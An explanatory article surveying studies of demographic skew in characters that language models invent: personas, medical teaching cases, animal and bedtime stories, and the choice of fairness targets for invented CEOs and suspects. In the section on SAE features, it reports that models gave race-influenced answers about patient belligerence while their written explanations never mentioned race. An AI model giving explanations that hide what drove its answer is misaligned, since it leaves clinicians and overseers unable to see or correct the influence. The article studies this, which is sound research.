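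A program can avoid this by choosing each persona's gender and ethnicity at random, in proportions the user sets, before the model writes the rest. In an informal test by van der Linden and colleagues, the chatbot Grok 4 did something similar without being told to. It searched for population figures, wrote a short program to sample from them and showed the user the probabilities. The researchers suggest that persona tools could also show four to eight personas at a time, with a bar showing which groups are missing.

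Random selection fixes the counts, but the model still fills in everything else. Grok's program drew on short lists of stereotyped names, such as Jamal Washington for a Black man and Wei Chen for an Asian one. The sample stories that Llama wrote with its explanation also rely on stereotypes. A Mexican-American baker makes empanadas, a Nigerian caterer is known for her jollof rice, and the owner of an Indian food truck is named Rohan. The African American chef is named Jamal, although the story makes her a woman, and she runs a soul food kitchen.

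## Invented patients in medical cases

Medical students learn to diagnose partly by working through vignettes, short descriptions of patients. Good vignettes take time to write because an expert has to keep the symptoms consistent, fit the case to the lesson and get the difficulty right. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 studies that used language models to write cases, exam questions and simulation scripts, mostly with fairly simple prompts. Software developers need invented patients too. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a test of mental-health chatbots that uses 100 of them.

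Medical cases have a better real-world benchmark than crime fiction, because researchers can count how many people in each group have a disease. These counts miss undiagnosed people, and some are old. One common estimate, that 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, comes from a 1980 study of Rochester, Minnesota. But a diagnosis is usually more direct evidence of illness than an arrest is of crime.

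### GPT-4's patients

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, now several generations old, to invent patients with each of 18 diseases. They ran ten prompts 100 times each per disease and compared the resulting 1,000 patients with published US figures. The prompts asked for demographic details because doctors normally begin a case with them, so the race and gender in these cases are elicited details.

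GPT-4 greatly exaggerated some real differences between groups. The real figures below are ones that Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) cite in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*:

| Disease | Group | GPT-4's patients | Real US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs | Black | 97% | 38% |
| Sarcoidosis | Women | 84% | 64% |
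| Rheumatoid arthritis | Women | 97% | 66% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 96% | 76% |

For other diseases, GPT-4 wrote about too few women. COVID-19 and colon cancer affect men and women at similar rates, but most of GPT-4's patients were men. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, found the same for heart disease. Men made up 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients, compared with about 50% of real ones. GPT-4 also wrote about too few Hispanic and Asian patients for most of the 18 diseases, but too many for hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

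Simple instructions didn't fix the problem. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in different groups, the results barely changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

They also tried prompts from "a medical educator in Norway". These produced more white patients for most diseases, but Black patients were still overrepresented among those with sarcoidosis. That is especially odd for Norway, because *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Diagnosis of Cardiac Sarcoidosis* reports that Scandinavian countries have the highest incidence of the disease.

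### A higher risk doesn't make a majority

Black Americans do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis. *Sarcoidosis in America*, an analysis of health care records, found 141.4 cases per 100,000 African American patients and 49.8 per 100,000 white patients. To see who has the disease, each group's rate has to be multiplied by its size. This table does so for 97,000 people, in roughly the proportions of the US population:

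| Group | People | Cases per 100,000 | Expected patients | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 59,000 | 49.8 | 29.4 | 55% |
| Black | 13,000 | 141.4 | 18.4 | 35% |
| Hispanic | 19,000 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 8% |
| Asian | 6,000 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 2% |

A Black person is nearly three times as likely as a white person to have sarcoidosis, but most patients are white because the white population is more than four times as large.

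A "typical" patient could therefore mean either the most common kind of patient or one from the group at highest risk. For sarcoidosis, a model that always chose the most common kind would make every patient white, and one that always chose the highest-risk group would make every patient Black. Either would be modal generation, and GPT-4 came close to making every patient Black.

Both would hide how large the difference in risk is. In the table, Black people are about 3.4 times as likely as everyone else to have the disease. A student who treated GPT-4's 1,000 cases as a random sample of patients would, by the same calculation, get a figure of about 180.

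### Later models

Newer models made similar errors. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that reason in writing before they answer. They collected 36,000 cases and compared their results with the published ones for GPT-4:

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
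| Median error in the share of Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
| Diseases with at least one racial group off by over 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Diseases with gender off by over 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Some errors ran in the other direction, which the medians don't show. For at least one disease, the share of Black patients was 12 percentage points too low in o3-mini's cases and 21 points too low in DeepSeek-R1's.

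Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases. The reasoning included statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but no figures. Reasoning that leaves out the size of each group could lead a model to choose the highest-risk group. The researchers suggest that writing out such associations may strengthen them, though 20 cases are too few to show that.

In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each write 100 cases for each of ten diseases. They told the models to follow the real racial distribution of each disease, but every model's cases differed significantly from that distribution for all ten.

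Some of the racial shares can be calculated from the published p-values. If all 100 patients belong to a group that makes up a share *q* of real patients, the chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch, is 100 × (1/*q* − 1). For sarcoidosis, the five models have the same p-value once the correction for multiple tests is undone. It corresponds to a chi-square of about 210, which gives a *q* of 32%. That is close to the Black share of real patients, so all five models probably made all 100 patients Black. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 probably made all 100 of their prostate cancer patients Black, while about 15% of real prostate cancer patients are Black.

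As with the personas, each case came from a separate request, which makes an instruction to follow a distribution hard to carry out.

The gender balance of invented patients has improved somewhat. Krieger and colleagues found that GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o did so in 11, by an average of 19 points. But 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients were still men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

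Models can also avoid guessing a patient's sex if the prompt lets them. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues wrote 50 cases that left out the patient's sex, which shouldn't affect the initial diagnosis. When four models had to answer "male" or "female", they all called every cardiology patient male and every rheumatology patient female, but these results rest on very few cases because the 50 cases covered 44 specialties. When the models could decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always declined, and the other three declined 58% to 84% of the time at a middle temperature setting.

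The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are only weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But they show that the problem persisted in models after GPT-4 and affected models from several companies.

### Changing the patient from inside the model

Ahsan and colleagues looked for where a model represents a patient's gender and race. This requires access to the numbers a model computes as it processes each word, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4, so they used OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with similar defaults. Women made up 98% of the sarcoidosis patients it invented and 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients.

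Their method, called activation patching, copies some of these numbers from one prompt into another. To turn a woman with multiple sclerosis into a man, they did the following:

1. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the numbers that one of its layers computed for the word "Male".
2. They asked for a case of multiple sclerosis. When the model reached the last part of the disease's name, they replaced that layer's numbers with the saved ones.
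3. They let the model write the case and checked the patient's gender.

To find the best place for the replacement, they tried different layers and words and gave each a score:

rewrite score = (*p*\* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

Here *p* and *p*\* are the probabilities of "Male" before and after the replacement. If the probability rises from 6% to 53%, the score is 0.47/0.94, or 0.5, because the probability rose by half the largest possible amount. The highest scores came from a middle layer, at the end of the disease's name. The model therefore represents a likely gender while it is still processing the request.

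At its original strength, the "Male" signal did not change the patients' gender. When the researchers at least doubled it, the model made every patient a man and wrote about as fluently as before. But a signal that strong might override the model's normal process, so this result doesn't prove that they had found how the model usually assigns gender.

A second experiment is better evidence. The researchers inserted the signal from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into requests for colon cancer cases. The share of women among the invented patients rose from 8% to 96%, even though the signal was not amplified. Evidently, the name of a disease can carry a gender signal even if the prompt never mentions men or women.

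Race was harder to change. It depended on both early and middle layers, and the results varied with the race the researchers were trying to produce:

| Disease | Most common race before | Race they tried to produce | Its share before | Its best share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Asian (74%) | Black | 2% | 88% |
| Hepatitis B | Asian (74%) | White | 10% | 61% |
| Hepatitis B | Asian (74%) | Hispanic | 1% | 99% |
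| Sarcoidosis | Black (69%) | Asian | 6% | 92% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black (69%) | White | 13% | 70% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black (69%) | Hispanic | 3% | 98% |

Each row shows the best result from 12 settings, and some of the other settings hardly worked. One setting that changed several neighbouring layers at once produced the intended race in 54% to 98% of cases across the six rows.

In a follow-up, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a tool that separates a model's internal numbers into features that each respond to a particular set of ideas. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration in hospital notes.

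The researchers then removed this feature and asked for new cases. The share of patients who were Black fell from 88% to 46% for cocaine abuse and from 99% to 73% for uterine fibroids. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the shares less, to 64% and 84%. The researchers count a lower share as better, but fibroids are more common among Black women, so the results should be compared with the share among real patients. Removing the feature worked less well in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes.

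In another test, the researchers strengthened the feature and asked whether patients were likely to become belligerent. The models answered yes much more often, but their written explanations never mentioned race. A doctor who read only the explanation would see no sign that race had affected the answer.

### Choosing the patient first

Changing a model's internal signals can turn nearly all the women with multiple sclerosis into men, but that only replaces one default with another. OLMo makes 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients women by default, so a developer would have to apply the male signal to about 19% of requests to match the real figure of 76%. It would be easier to choose each patient's sex at random first, as a program can do for personas.

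Some developers already set some patient traits without using a language model. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a British project that takes each patient's age and gender from Synthea UK, a program designed to match the country's population, then uses GPT-4o to add further details. For *VERA-MH*, clinicians decided how many patients should be at each level of suicide risk, then assigned the other traits at random.

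Even so, GPT-4o gave almost every patient in the British project an allergy to penicillin until the developers revised the prompt. Randomly assigning each trait independently of the others also removes real connections, such as one between age and social isolation.

A model can get the illness itself wrong. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, gave four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, the demographics of psychiatric patients and had them fill in a standard depression questionnaire for each patient. About 18% of the invented patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults. The models also failed to reproduce the real differences between Black, Hispanic and white people. Each patient looked plausible, so a teacher reading one case at a time would be unlikely to notice these errors.

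### Should a teaching case be typical?

One defence of these cases is that teaching cases are supposed to be typical. A student learning about sarcoidosis for the first time needs a recognisable example, and a teacher may choose a Black patient to show that Black people are at higher risk. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that models may be writing prototypes of each disease rather than a representative sample of patients. The prompts contributed to this by asking for "a patient" without saying whether to choose a typical or a random one.

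This defence is reasonable for a single case, but less so for a course that uses many. It works better for symptoms than for demographics. A cough can be typical of sarcoidosis because most patients have one, but most American patients with the disease aren't Black. It also can't explain why 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients were men, when about half of real patients are women.

It is much less certain whether such cases lead to worse diagnoses. *Learning strategy impacts medical diagnostic reasoning in early learners* found that beginners gave more weight to a diagnosis when they recognised the description of its symptoms. Familiar kinds of patients could plausibly have a similar effect, but the study didn't test race or gender. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O’Malley, 2025) cites a pilot study in which a wider range of people in medical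 illustrations helped viewers identify skin conditions on darker skin. But skin colour changes what a rash looks like, so the result may not apply to written cases about other diseases.

There is more evidence about how a patient's race and gender affect the models' own diagnoses. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 a case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat and changed only race and gender. GPT-4 correctly ranked infectious mononucleosis first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the others, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Across all 19 cases in the experiment, no group consistently got worse diagnoses. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes another study that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's accuracy.

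These experiments can't show what students learn from the cases a model writes. Docking and colleagues call for research on whether the skewed cases affect clinical decisions and harm patients. Researchers could teach one group of students with GPT-4's sarcoidosis cases and another with cases that match the real mix of patients, then compare how often each group misses the disease in white men.

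## Animal and children's stories: gender left out or assumed

Animal stories are a useful test of a model's defaults because there are no official figures on the gender of talking animals. Such figures do show how many nurses are women and how many people with sarcoidosis are Black, so a developer whose model makes nearly all nurses women can point to the real workforce. The developer can't defend making nearly all bears male in the same way, since about half of real bears are female.

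Finkley and colleagues give two more reasons for studying animals in *Neutrality Bites*. Human authors show more gender bias when writing about animals than about people, and AI developers have probably done less to correct gender bias in animal stories than in stories about doctors or flight attendants.

### 23,800 very short stories

The researchers gave six models an opening such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving," and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals, four settings and up to three temperatures, and collected 50 stories from each model for every combination.

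They sorted the stories by whether each one referred to the animal as "she", as "he", with a neutral pronoun ("it" or "they"), or only by name, as in "the pig". A program matched pronouns to characters, so that a farmer's "she" wouldn't count as the bear's. The researchers checked 50 stories from each category and found ten errors among the 200, all of them stories the program had wrongly labelled female. They don't describe reviewing the whole female category, so the female share may be slightly too high.

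| Model | Neutral pronoun or animal name | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All stories | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |

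Gender varied widely by animal. Birds were neutral or ungendered in 96% of stories and cats in 82%, while two-thirds of dogs were male. Only 8 of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear. More than half of the female animals were cats.

Finkley and colleagues say that the setting, like the temperature, had little effect, but the share of male animals ranged from 32% in stories set at the river to 46% in those set at the store. They had thought the kitchen might suggest a female character, but only 1.8% of the kitchen stories had female animals.

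### What people wrote

The opening came from *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project by The Pudding. Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher on *Neutrality Bites*, had worked on the project. About 1,300 people completed the river version without knowing that the survey was about gender.

| River stories | Neutral pronoun or animal name | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
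| Six models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |

Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write about a female animal, but that figure uses the models' stories from all four settings. For the river alone, they were a little under five times less likely. The models' stories also had about a fifth fewer male animals than people's did, and four-fifths fewer female ones.

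The respondents were mostly readers of The Pudding, so they may not be typical of the public. Female animals are more common in published books than in either group's stories. In about 300 popular picture books, The Pudding found roughly two male animals for every female one, and only 2% of the animals were called "it". The Pudding suggests that neutral wording is easier to keep up in a very short story, so the models might use it less in a full-length bedtime story.

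### Does neutral wording hide a male default?

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording makes a model look fairer than it is. The models gave 57% of the animals no gender, but when they did choose one, they chose male 95% of the time. A child would therefore meet many male animals, many ungendered ones and almost no female ones. Walsh says in *Why are all the bears boys?* (Seattle's Child) that neutrality seems like a good thing "on the surface" but that female characters "got totally suppressed". The researchers want developers to spread genders more evenly across characters instead of avoiding gender.

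There is a good case for neutral wording, however, because the prompt doesn't give the pig's gender and a three-sentence story about a trip to the river doesn't need it. Leaving it out follows the prompt most faithfully, just as a bracketed blank in a police draft is better than an invented description. Neutral wording also lets a child imagine the pig as a girl.

When a story doesn't state a character's gender, many readers may still imagine a boy. The Pudding cites a 1987 study, *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, of how mothers described picture-book characters with no stated gender. Both "the pig" and "it" leave the gender open, but "it" can make a talking character seem less like a person. The models used "it" about twice as often as they avoided pronouns altogether.

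Faithfulness to the prompt can't explain the models' behaviour, because the prompt gave no more information about a dog's gender than about a bird's. GPT-5.1 wrote about birds neutrally 99.3% of the time, yet made more than 77% of its dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice male. In the river stories, the models were more neutral than people about every animal except dogs. They were most neutral about birds and cats, the two that people most often made female. This supports the concern that neutral wording replaces female characters in particular.

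But neutral wording doesn't seem to be the main reason female animals are so rare, because the models that used it least, Gemini and GPT-5.1, wrote about fewer of them than OLMo and Claude did. Between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1, the neutral share fell by 24 points, the male share rose by 25 and the female share fell by 1. A developer who only discouraged neutral wording might therefore get more male animals and hardly any more female ones.

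Comparing six models that differ in many ways can't settle the question or show whether anyone trained them to be neutral, as Finkley and colleagues suspect. Testing OLMo 3 at each stage of training, as Gadhia and colleagues did with invented workers, would be more informative. Other audits found that models overrepresented women in many professional jobs, so the male default isn't general. Developers may have worked on stories about human jobs and overlooked animals, but this finding doesn't prove it.

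No count can show whether a story should leave a gender open or choose one. It can show that these models did neither consistently.

### When only the listener's gender changes

A prompt can also state a gender without giving it to any character. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words for either a daughter or a son. The prompts also varied the narrator across 12 roles, such as mother, uncle and family doctor, and the family's country of origin across 35 countries. Each model wrote five stories for each combination. The researchers compared the 62,711 stories that remained after they removed failures and unmatched stories.

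They counted words from published lists. Agency words concern acting and achieving, while communion words concern caring and relationships. These are the rates per 1,000 words, with the percentage changes adjusted for differences between the matched groups:

| Kind of word | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
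| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The ratio of agency to communion words, which measures the overall shift in roles, was about 1.16 times as high in stories for sons (1.085/0.933). All 15 models with enough usable stories had a higher ratio for sons, and the difference was statistically significant for 14. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest shift, with a ratio about 49% higher for sons. GPT-4.1 shifted the balance mainly by using fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B reached a similar balance by using more agency words.

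The differences are too small to notice in one story. The stories averaged about 185 words, and sons' stories had roughly one more agency word in every two stories and one fewer sociability word in each story than daughters' stories. The career difference is large, but it comes from only 320 words in the whole collection, so it is weak evidence of which jobs the models treated as suitable for boys or girls.

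It's also unclear how well the word counts reflect what happens in the stories. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their ratings of warmth matched the communion counts fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was only 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability. A son's story can use more words like "brave" or "strong" even if its hero doesn't do anything bolder.

The counts cover every character, so they can't show whether the model changed the hero's gender to match the child's. Some of the shift may come from the model writing about girls for daughters and boys for sons. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When only the user's name changed, the model was slightly more likely to write a female main character for users with female names.

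### Narrators, countries and languages

The main pattern held for all 12 narrators. On average, having a male narrator had little effect on the gap in agency or communion words but widened the gap in sociability words. Stories that fathers requested had about 22% fewer sociability words for sons than for daughters, while the gap was 9% in stories that grandmothers requested.

When the researchers combined the models, the difference also went in the same direction for all 35 countries, though its size varied and individual models sometimes reversed it. Stories for sons had 0.4% more agency words when the family came from the Philippines and 16% more when it came from Iran. They had 2% fewer communion words for India and 13% fewer for Japan. These figures measure how models respond to a country's name, not how parents there treat their children.

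Two related studies suggest that the result extends beyond these prompts. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,531 stories from three models and found 55% more details about the main character's appearance when the child was a girl. "Flower" and "garden" were more typical of stories for daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" of stories for sons. In the children's stories that Ouyang and colleagues collected, the two larger models used more communion words for girls in all eight languages. The Swahili result is less certain because many of the outputs failed the language check.

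### Known and assumed interests

Setting a story in a garden is tailoring if a parent writes that their daughter loves gardens, but it assumes an interest if the parent mentions only a daughter. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when a child's interests are unknown, changing the child's gender shouldn't systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. Their results show a shift in emphasis but don't establish that the stories narrow a child's options. More than 98% of the stories for both daughters and sons included both agency and communion words.

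Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a case for using demographic clues in some contexts, because it might please more users on average. Suppose 60% of girls and 40% of boys prefer a garden story to a dragon story. A model that always wrote about gardens for girls and dragons for boys would suit 60% of each group. But it would disappoint the other 40% every time, and over many bedtimes the girls in that 40% would hear very few dragon stories. A parent can correct the guess by naming an interest, but only if they notice the pattern.

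A counterfactual test could show whether a model is tailoring a story to a child's interests or making assumptions based on gender. The prompts would state the same interest for a daughter and a son. If both loved dragons and the daughter still got a gentler story, that interest couldn't explain the difference.

Leaving out the child's gender might not give a neutral story either. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked seven models to recommend universities and neighbourhoods. When users didn't reveal their race, the recommendations were close to those for white users. Similarly, a model asked for a story for "my child" could write the one it would write for a son, or the one it would write for a daughter. Rooein and colleagues included such requests, but the words they found most typical of the resulting stories, such as "shared" and "explore",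 don't clearly resemble those typical of stories for sons or for daughters.

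## An invented chief executive: what should the output be compared with?

Zheng and colleagues (August 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create "a CEO in the United States" 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of the country's residents. Chance is unlikely to explain the results, because a model that wrote about women half the time would reach 77% in only about 1 in 400 batches of 30.

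The models wrote about too many women compared with any of these figures or with an equal split. But a model that made 40% of its CEOs women would have too many compared with real chief executives and too few compared with residents. Similarly, comparing suspects with arrest figures can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them with population figures.

None of these figures comes with a reason why the output should match it. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. The usual definitions of fairness don't solve it, because they apply to decisions about real people. Equality of opportunity, for example, could require a bank to approve the same share of people in each group who would repay a loan. But an invented CEO belongs to no group until the model writes about her. The researchers examined 13 such definitions and found that none supplies a target.

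In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that more than half also fail to specify whether a model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

### Four choices behind a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a target has to defend four choices, which they call commitments:

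1. **What the evaluation is about.** The evaluator says what the output is for and what counts as one unit of it. The researchers chose ordinary characters in a present-day setting, with each main character counting once.
2. **Whose representation matters.** The evaluator names a population and explains why its members should count for this use. For an American CEO, they chose everyone who lives in the United States.
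3. **How to divide representation among them.** They gave every resident equal weight, so each group's target is its share of the population.
4. **Which data and categories to use.** They used censuses, surveys and population estimates.

The target is therefore the same for every job. Women should be 49.8% of a model's American CEOs, and also 49.8% of its nurses and cleaners.

The second choice is the most disputable, because the prompt names both a job and a country. The researchers argue for using the country because the prompt calls for someone from American society, so anyone who treats some members of that society as unsuited to the role needs a reason. Workforce figures record who got the job. Education, hiring, promotion and discrimination all affect who gets it, and the figures can't be used to separate the fair influences from the unfair ones. An evaluator who uses them as a target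 is committed to reproducing the result, whatever caused it.

Zheng and colleagues would accept workforce shares as the comparison if the stated aim were to reflect the workforce accurately, as in a labour-market simulation or a historical reconstruction. The company testing its scheduling app on invented housekeepers has such an aim, but a novelist who needs one CEO usually doesn't.

Someone could reply that "a CEO in the United States" most naturally means one of the people who actually run American companies. The researchers concede that the wording doesn't settle this and that they are adopting a premise. The population figures also include children, who don't run companies. A target based on adults qualified for the job would exclude them, but it would need its own defence, since qualifications also reflect unequal opportunities. Still, the researchers are right that workforce shares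 don't become the target just because the figures are accurate.

Even when the target is justified, a gap between it and the output shows unfairness only if two further premises hold. The first is that, for invented characters, unfairness consists of distance from the right target. Someone who thinks fairness only requires every group to appear now and then would reject this. The second is that the measured gap is a good enough estimate of that distance. The estimate could be poor because the sample is too small, because the census describes the population badly, or because a better-justified target exists. Collecting more stories helps only with the small sample.

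### How large is the gap?

Zheng and colleagues measure the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common:

JSD(*q*, *p*) = H(*m*) − ½[H(*q*) + H(*p*)]

Here *q* is the model's distribution, *p* is the comparator, *m* is the average of the two, and H is entropy in bits. Suppose 90% of a model's CEOs are women. Compared with an equal split, *m* is 70% women:

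0.881 − ½(0.469 + 1) = 0.15

Compared with a workforce that is 33% women, *m* is 61.5% women:

0.961 − ½(0.469 + 0.915) = 0.27

The same CEOs are therefore almost twice as far from the target if the target is the workforce. For other jobs the choice matters even more. Suppose a model makes all its nurses and engineers women, and that women are 90% of real nurses and 15% of real engineers:

| Invented workers, all women | Divergence from an equal split | Divergence from the workforce |
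|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Engineers | 0.31 | 0.68 |

The nurses nearly match the workforce, but the engineers are far from matching it. The researchers found that the choice of comparison also mattered in the models' American stories. Using workforce shares instead of population shares changed the gender divergence for a typical job by 0.14 to 0.17. The average across all six jobs rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, because the divergence fell for some jobs and rose for others.

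The benchmark AP-Bench compares 51,840 generated characters with the population target. Six models wrote stories and character descriptions about people in six jobs and 12 countries, with 30 outputs for each combination. Half the prompts required the model to state the character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation.

The headline divergences range from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. Models that matched the population exactly would still have scored up to about 0.033 because the samples were small. The scores average race, religion and sexual orientation, and come only from the prompts that required those traits. They don't include gender, so they don't measure how often the invented CEOs were women.

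Much of the headline gap comes from sexual orientation, for which the divergence ranged from 0.776 for GPT-5.6 to 0.933 for Claude Sonnet 5. In the countries with usable figures, 94% to 98% of people are heterosexual. Divergences that large are possible only if, on average, at least three-quarters of each model's characters, and over 90% of Claude's, were not heterosexual. The instruction to state an orientation may have prompted the models to choose an unusual one. If so, the result would be a poor guide to how often they write about gay characters when they aren't asked to state an orientation.

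A separate experiment supports this caution. When a prompt for a nurse, engineer or CEO didn't mention gender, 79% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's characters were women. The figure was 48% when the prompt required the model to state the gender, and 67% when it required all four traits. Any judgement about the model's fairness would depend on which of these prompts people use.

To see how much the target matters, Zheng and colleagues compared the same characters with equal shares for every category instead of population shares. The divergence for a given job, country and format changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. The overall scores changed much less (for example, from 0.561 to 0.493 for GPT-5.6) because increases and decreases partly cancelled out. If the limit on acceptable divergence had been 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the results would have switched between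 passing and failing, depending on the model and the limit.

### Rival standards for a CEO and a suspect

The standards differ more sharply for a suspect than for a CEO, because people generally want their group to appear among chief executives and don't want it to appear among criminals. Zheng and colleagues didn't include suspects in their benchmark. The arrest and population figures in the last column are the American ones for 2017 given earlier:

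| Standard | Women among CEOs | Black people among suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the workforce, or arrests | 33% | 27% |
| Mirror the population | 49.8% | 13% |
| Balance the groups | 50% | 25%, with four racial groups |
| Leave the trait out | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ask the user | The user's choice | The user's choice |

The output could be compared with the real workforce, since a model that misrepresents who does a job can mislead people. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, argue that researchers have neglected this concern, which matters especially in areas like health care and fact-checking. They define bias as distance from whichever distribution an application needs. In test sentences linking men and women to 225 jobs, Llama and Qwen chat models showed no bias compared with a 50/50 standard but notable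 bias compared with real workforce shares. Further training towards those shares cut the gap by 50% to 62% in two Llama models. Developers can therefore train a model towards either equality or the real workforce, and they need to decide which they want.

For a suspect, the equivalent is to match arrest shares, which depend partly on whom the police stop. Even perfect crime statistics wouldn't show who committed a particular crime. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) distinguish reporting a statistic about a group from using it to judge an individual. A model should give the correct statistic when a user asks which group has the highest recorded crime rate, but it shouldn't guess from race when a security guard asks which of four shoppers was involved in a theft.

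Huang and colleagues prove that factual accuracy limits how evenly a model can spread its answers over groups. With four options, a model that gives the statistically correct group 70% of the time can score at most 0.68 out of 1 for evenness. But this limit applies only when accuracy and evenness are measured on the same questions, so a model that recognises which questions call for a statistic can be accurate on those and even-handed on the rest. For the shoppers, Huang and colleagues want the model to choose at random. Declining to choose would be better, because a random choice is fair between groups but still accuses someone without evidence.

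**Mirroring the population** gives everyone in a country the same claim to appear in any role, and it doesn't carry past hiring discrimination into new stories. It also gives the same result however finely an auditor divides the groups, because splitting a category in two produces two population shares that add up to the original.

One difficulty is that many prompts don't name a place. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) points out that a technology conference in Silicon Valley would have a different mix of people from one in Nairobi, and concludes that a generic conference has no correct mix to match.

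The population standard works poorly for suspects because it is based on the idea that being portrayed is a benefit everyone should share. That makes sense for doctors and CEOs, but few people would object if their group were underrepresented among robbers.

One possible standard is an equal share for each group, which keeps small groups visible. Jewish people are about 1.7% of Americans, so 20 stories that matched the population would probably include no Jewish CEO. With equal shares for the seven religious categories in AP-Bench, they would probably include about three. But the result depends on the categories. If an auditor divided "Christian" into Catholic and Protestant, Christians would get two of eight shares instead of one of seven.

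A corrective target could instead favour only groups that have suffered exclusion. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose this, but they point out that "show more minorities" doesn't specify a number. Someone has to choose the groups, decide how much to raise their shares and say whose shares should fall. For example, doubling the weight of a group that makes up 10% of the population would raise its target to 18% (0.2/1.1). Small groups also aren't necessarily disadvantaged.

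Equal shares look strange for suspects, because a quarter of American suspects would then be Asian, far above Asian people's share of either arrests or the population. Equal shares also wouldn't mean equal harm. Wang and colleagues base one of their tests on the view that assumptions do more harm when they match a stereotype, so wrongly assuming a Muslim is a terrorist is worse than wrongly assuming an atheist is. A model that spread its terrorism suspects evenly across religions could still harm Muslims the most.

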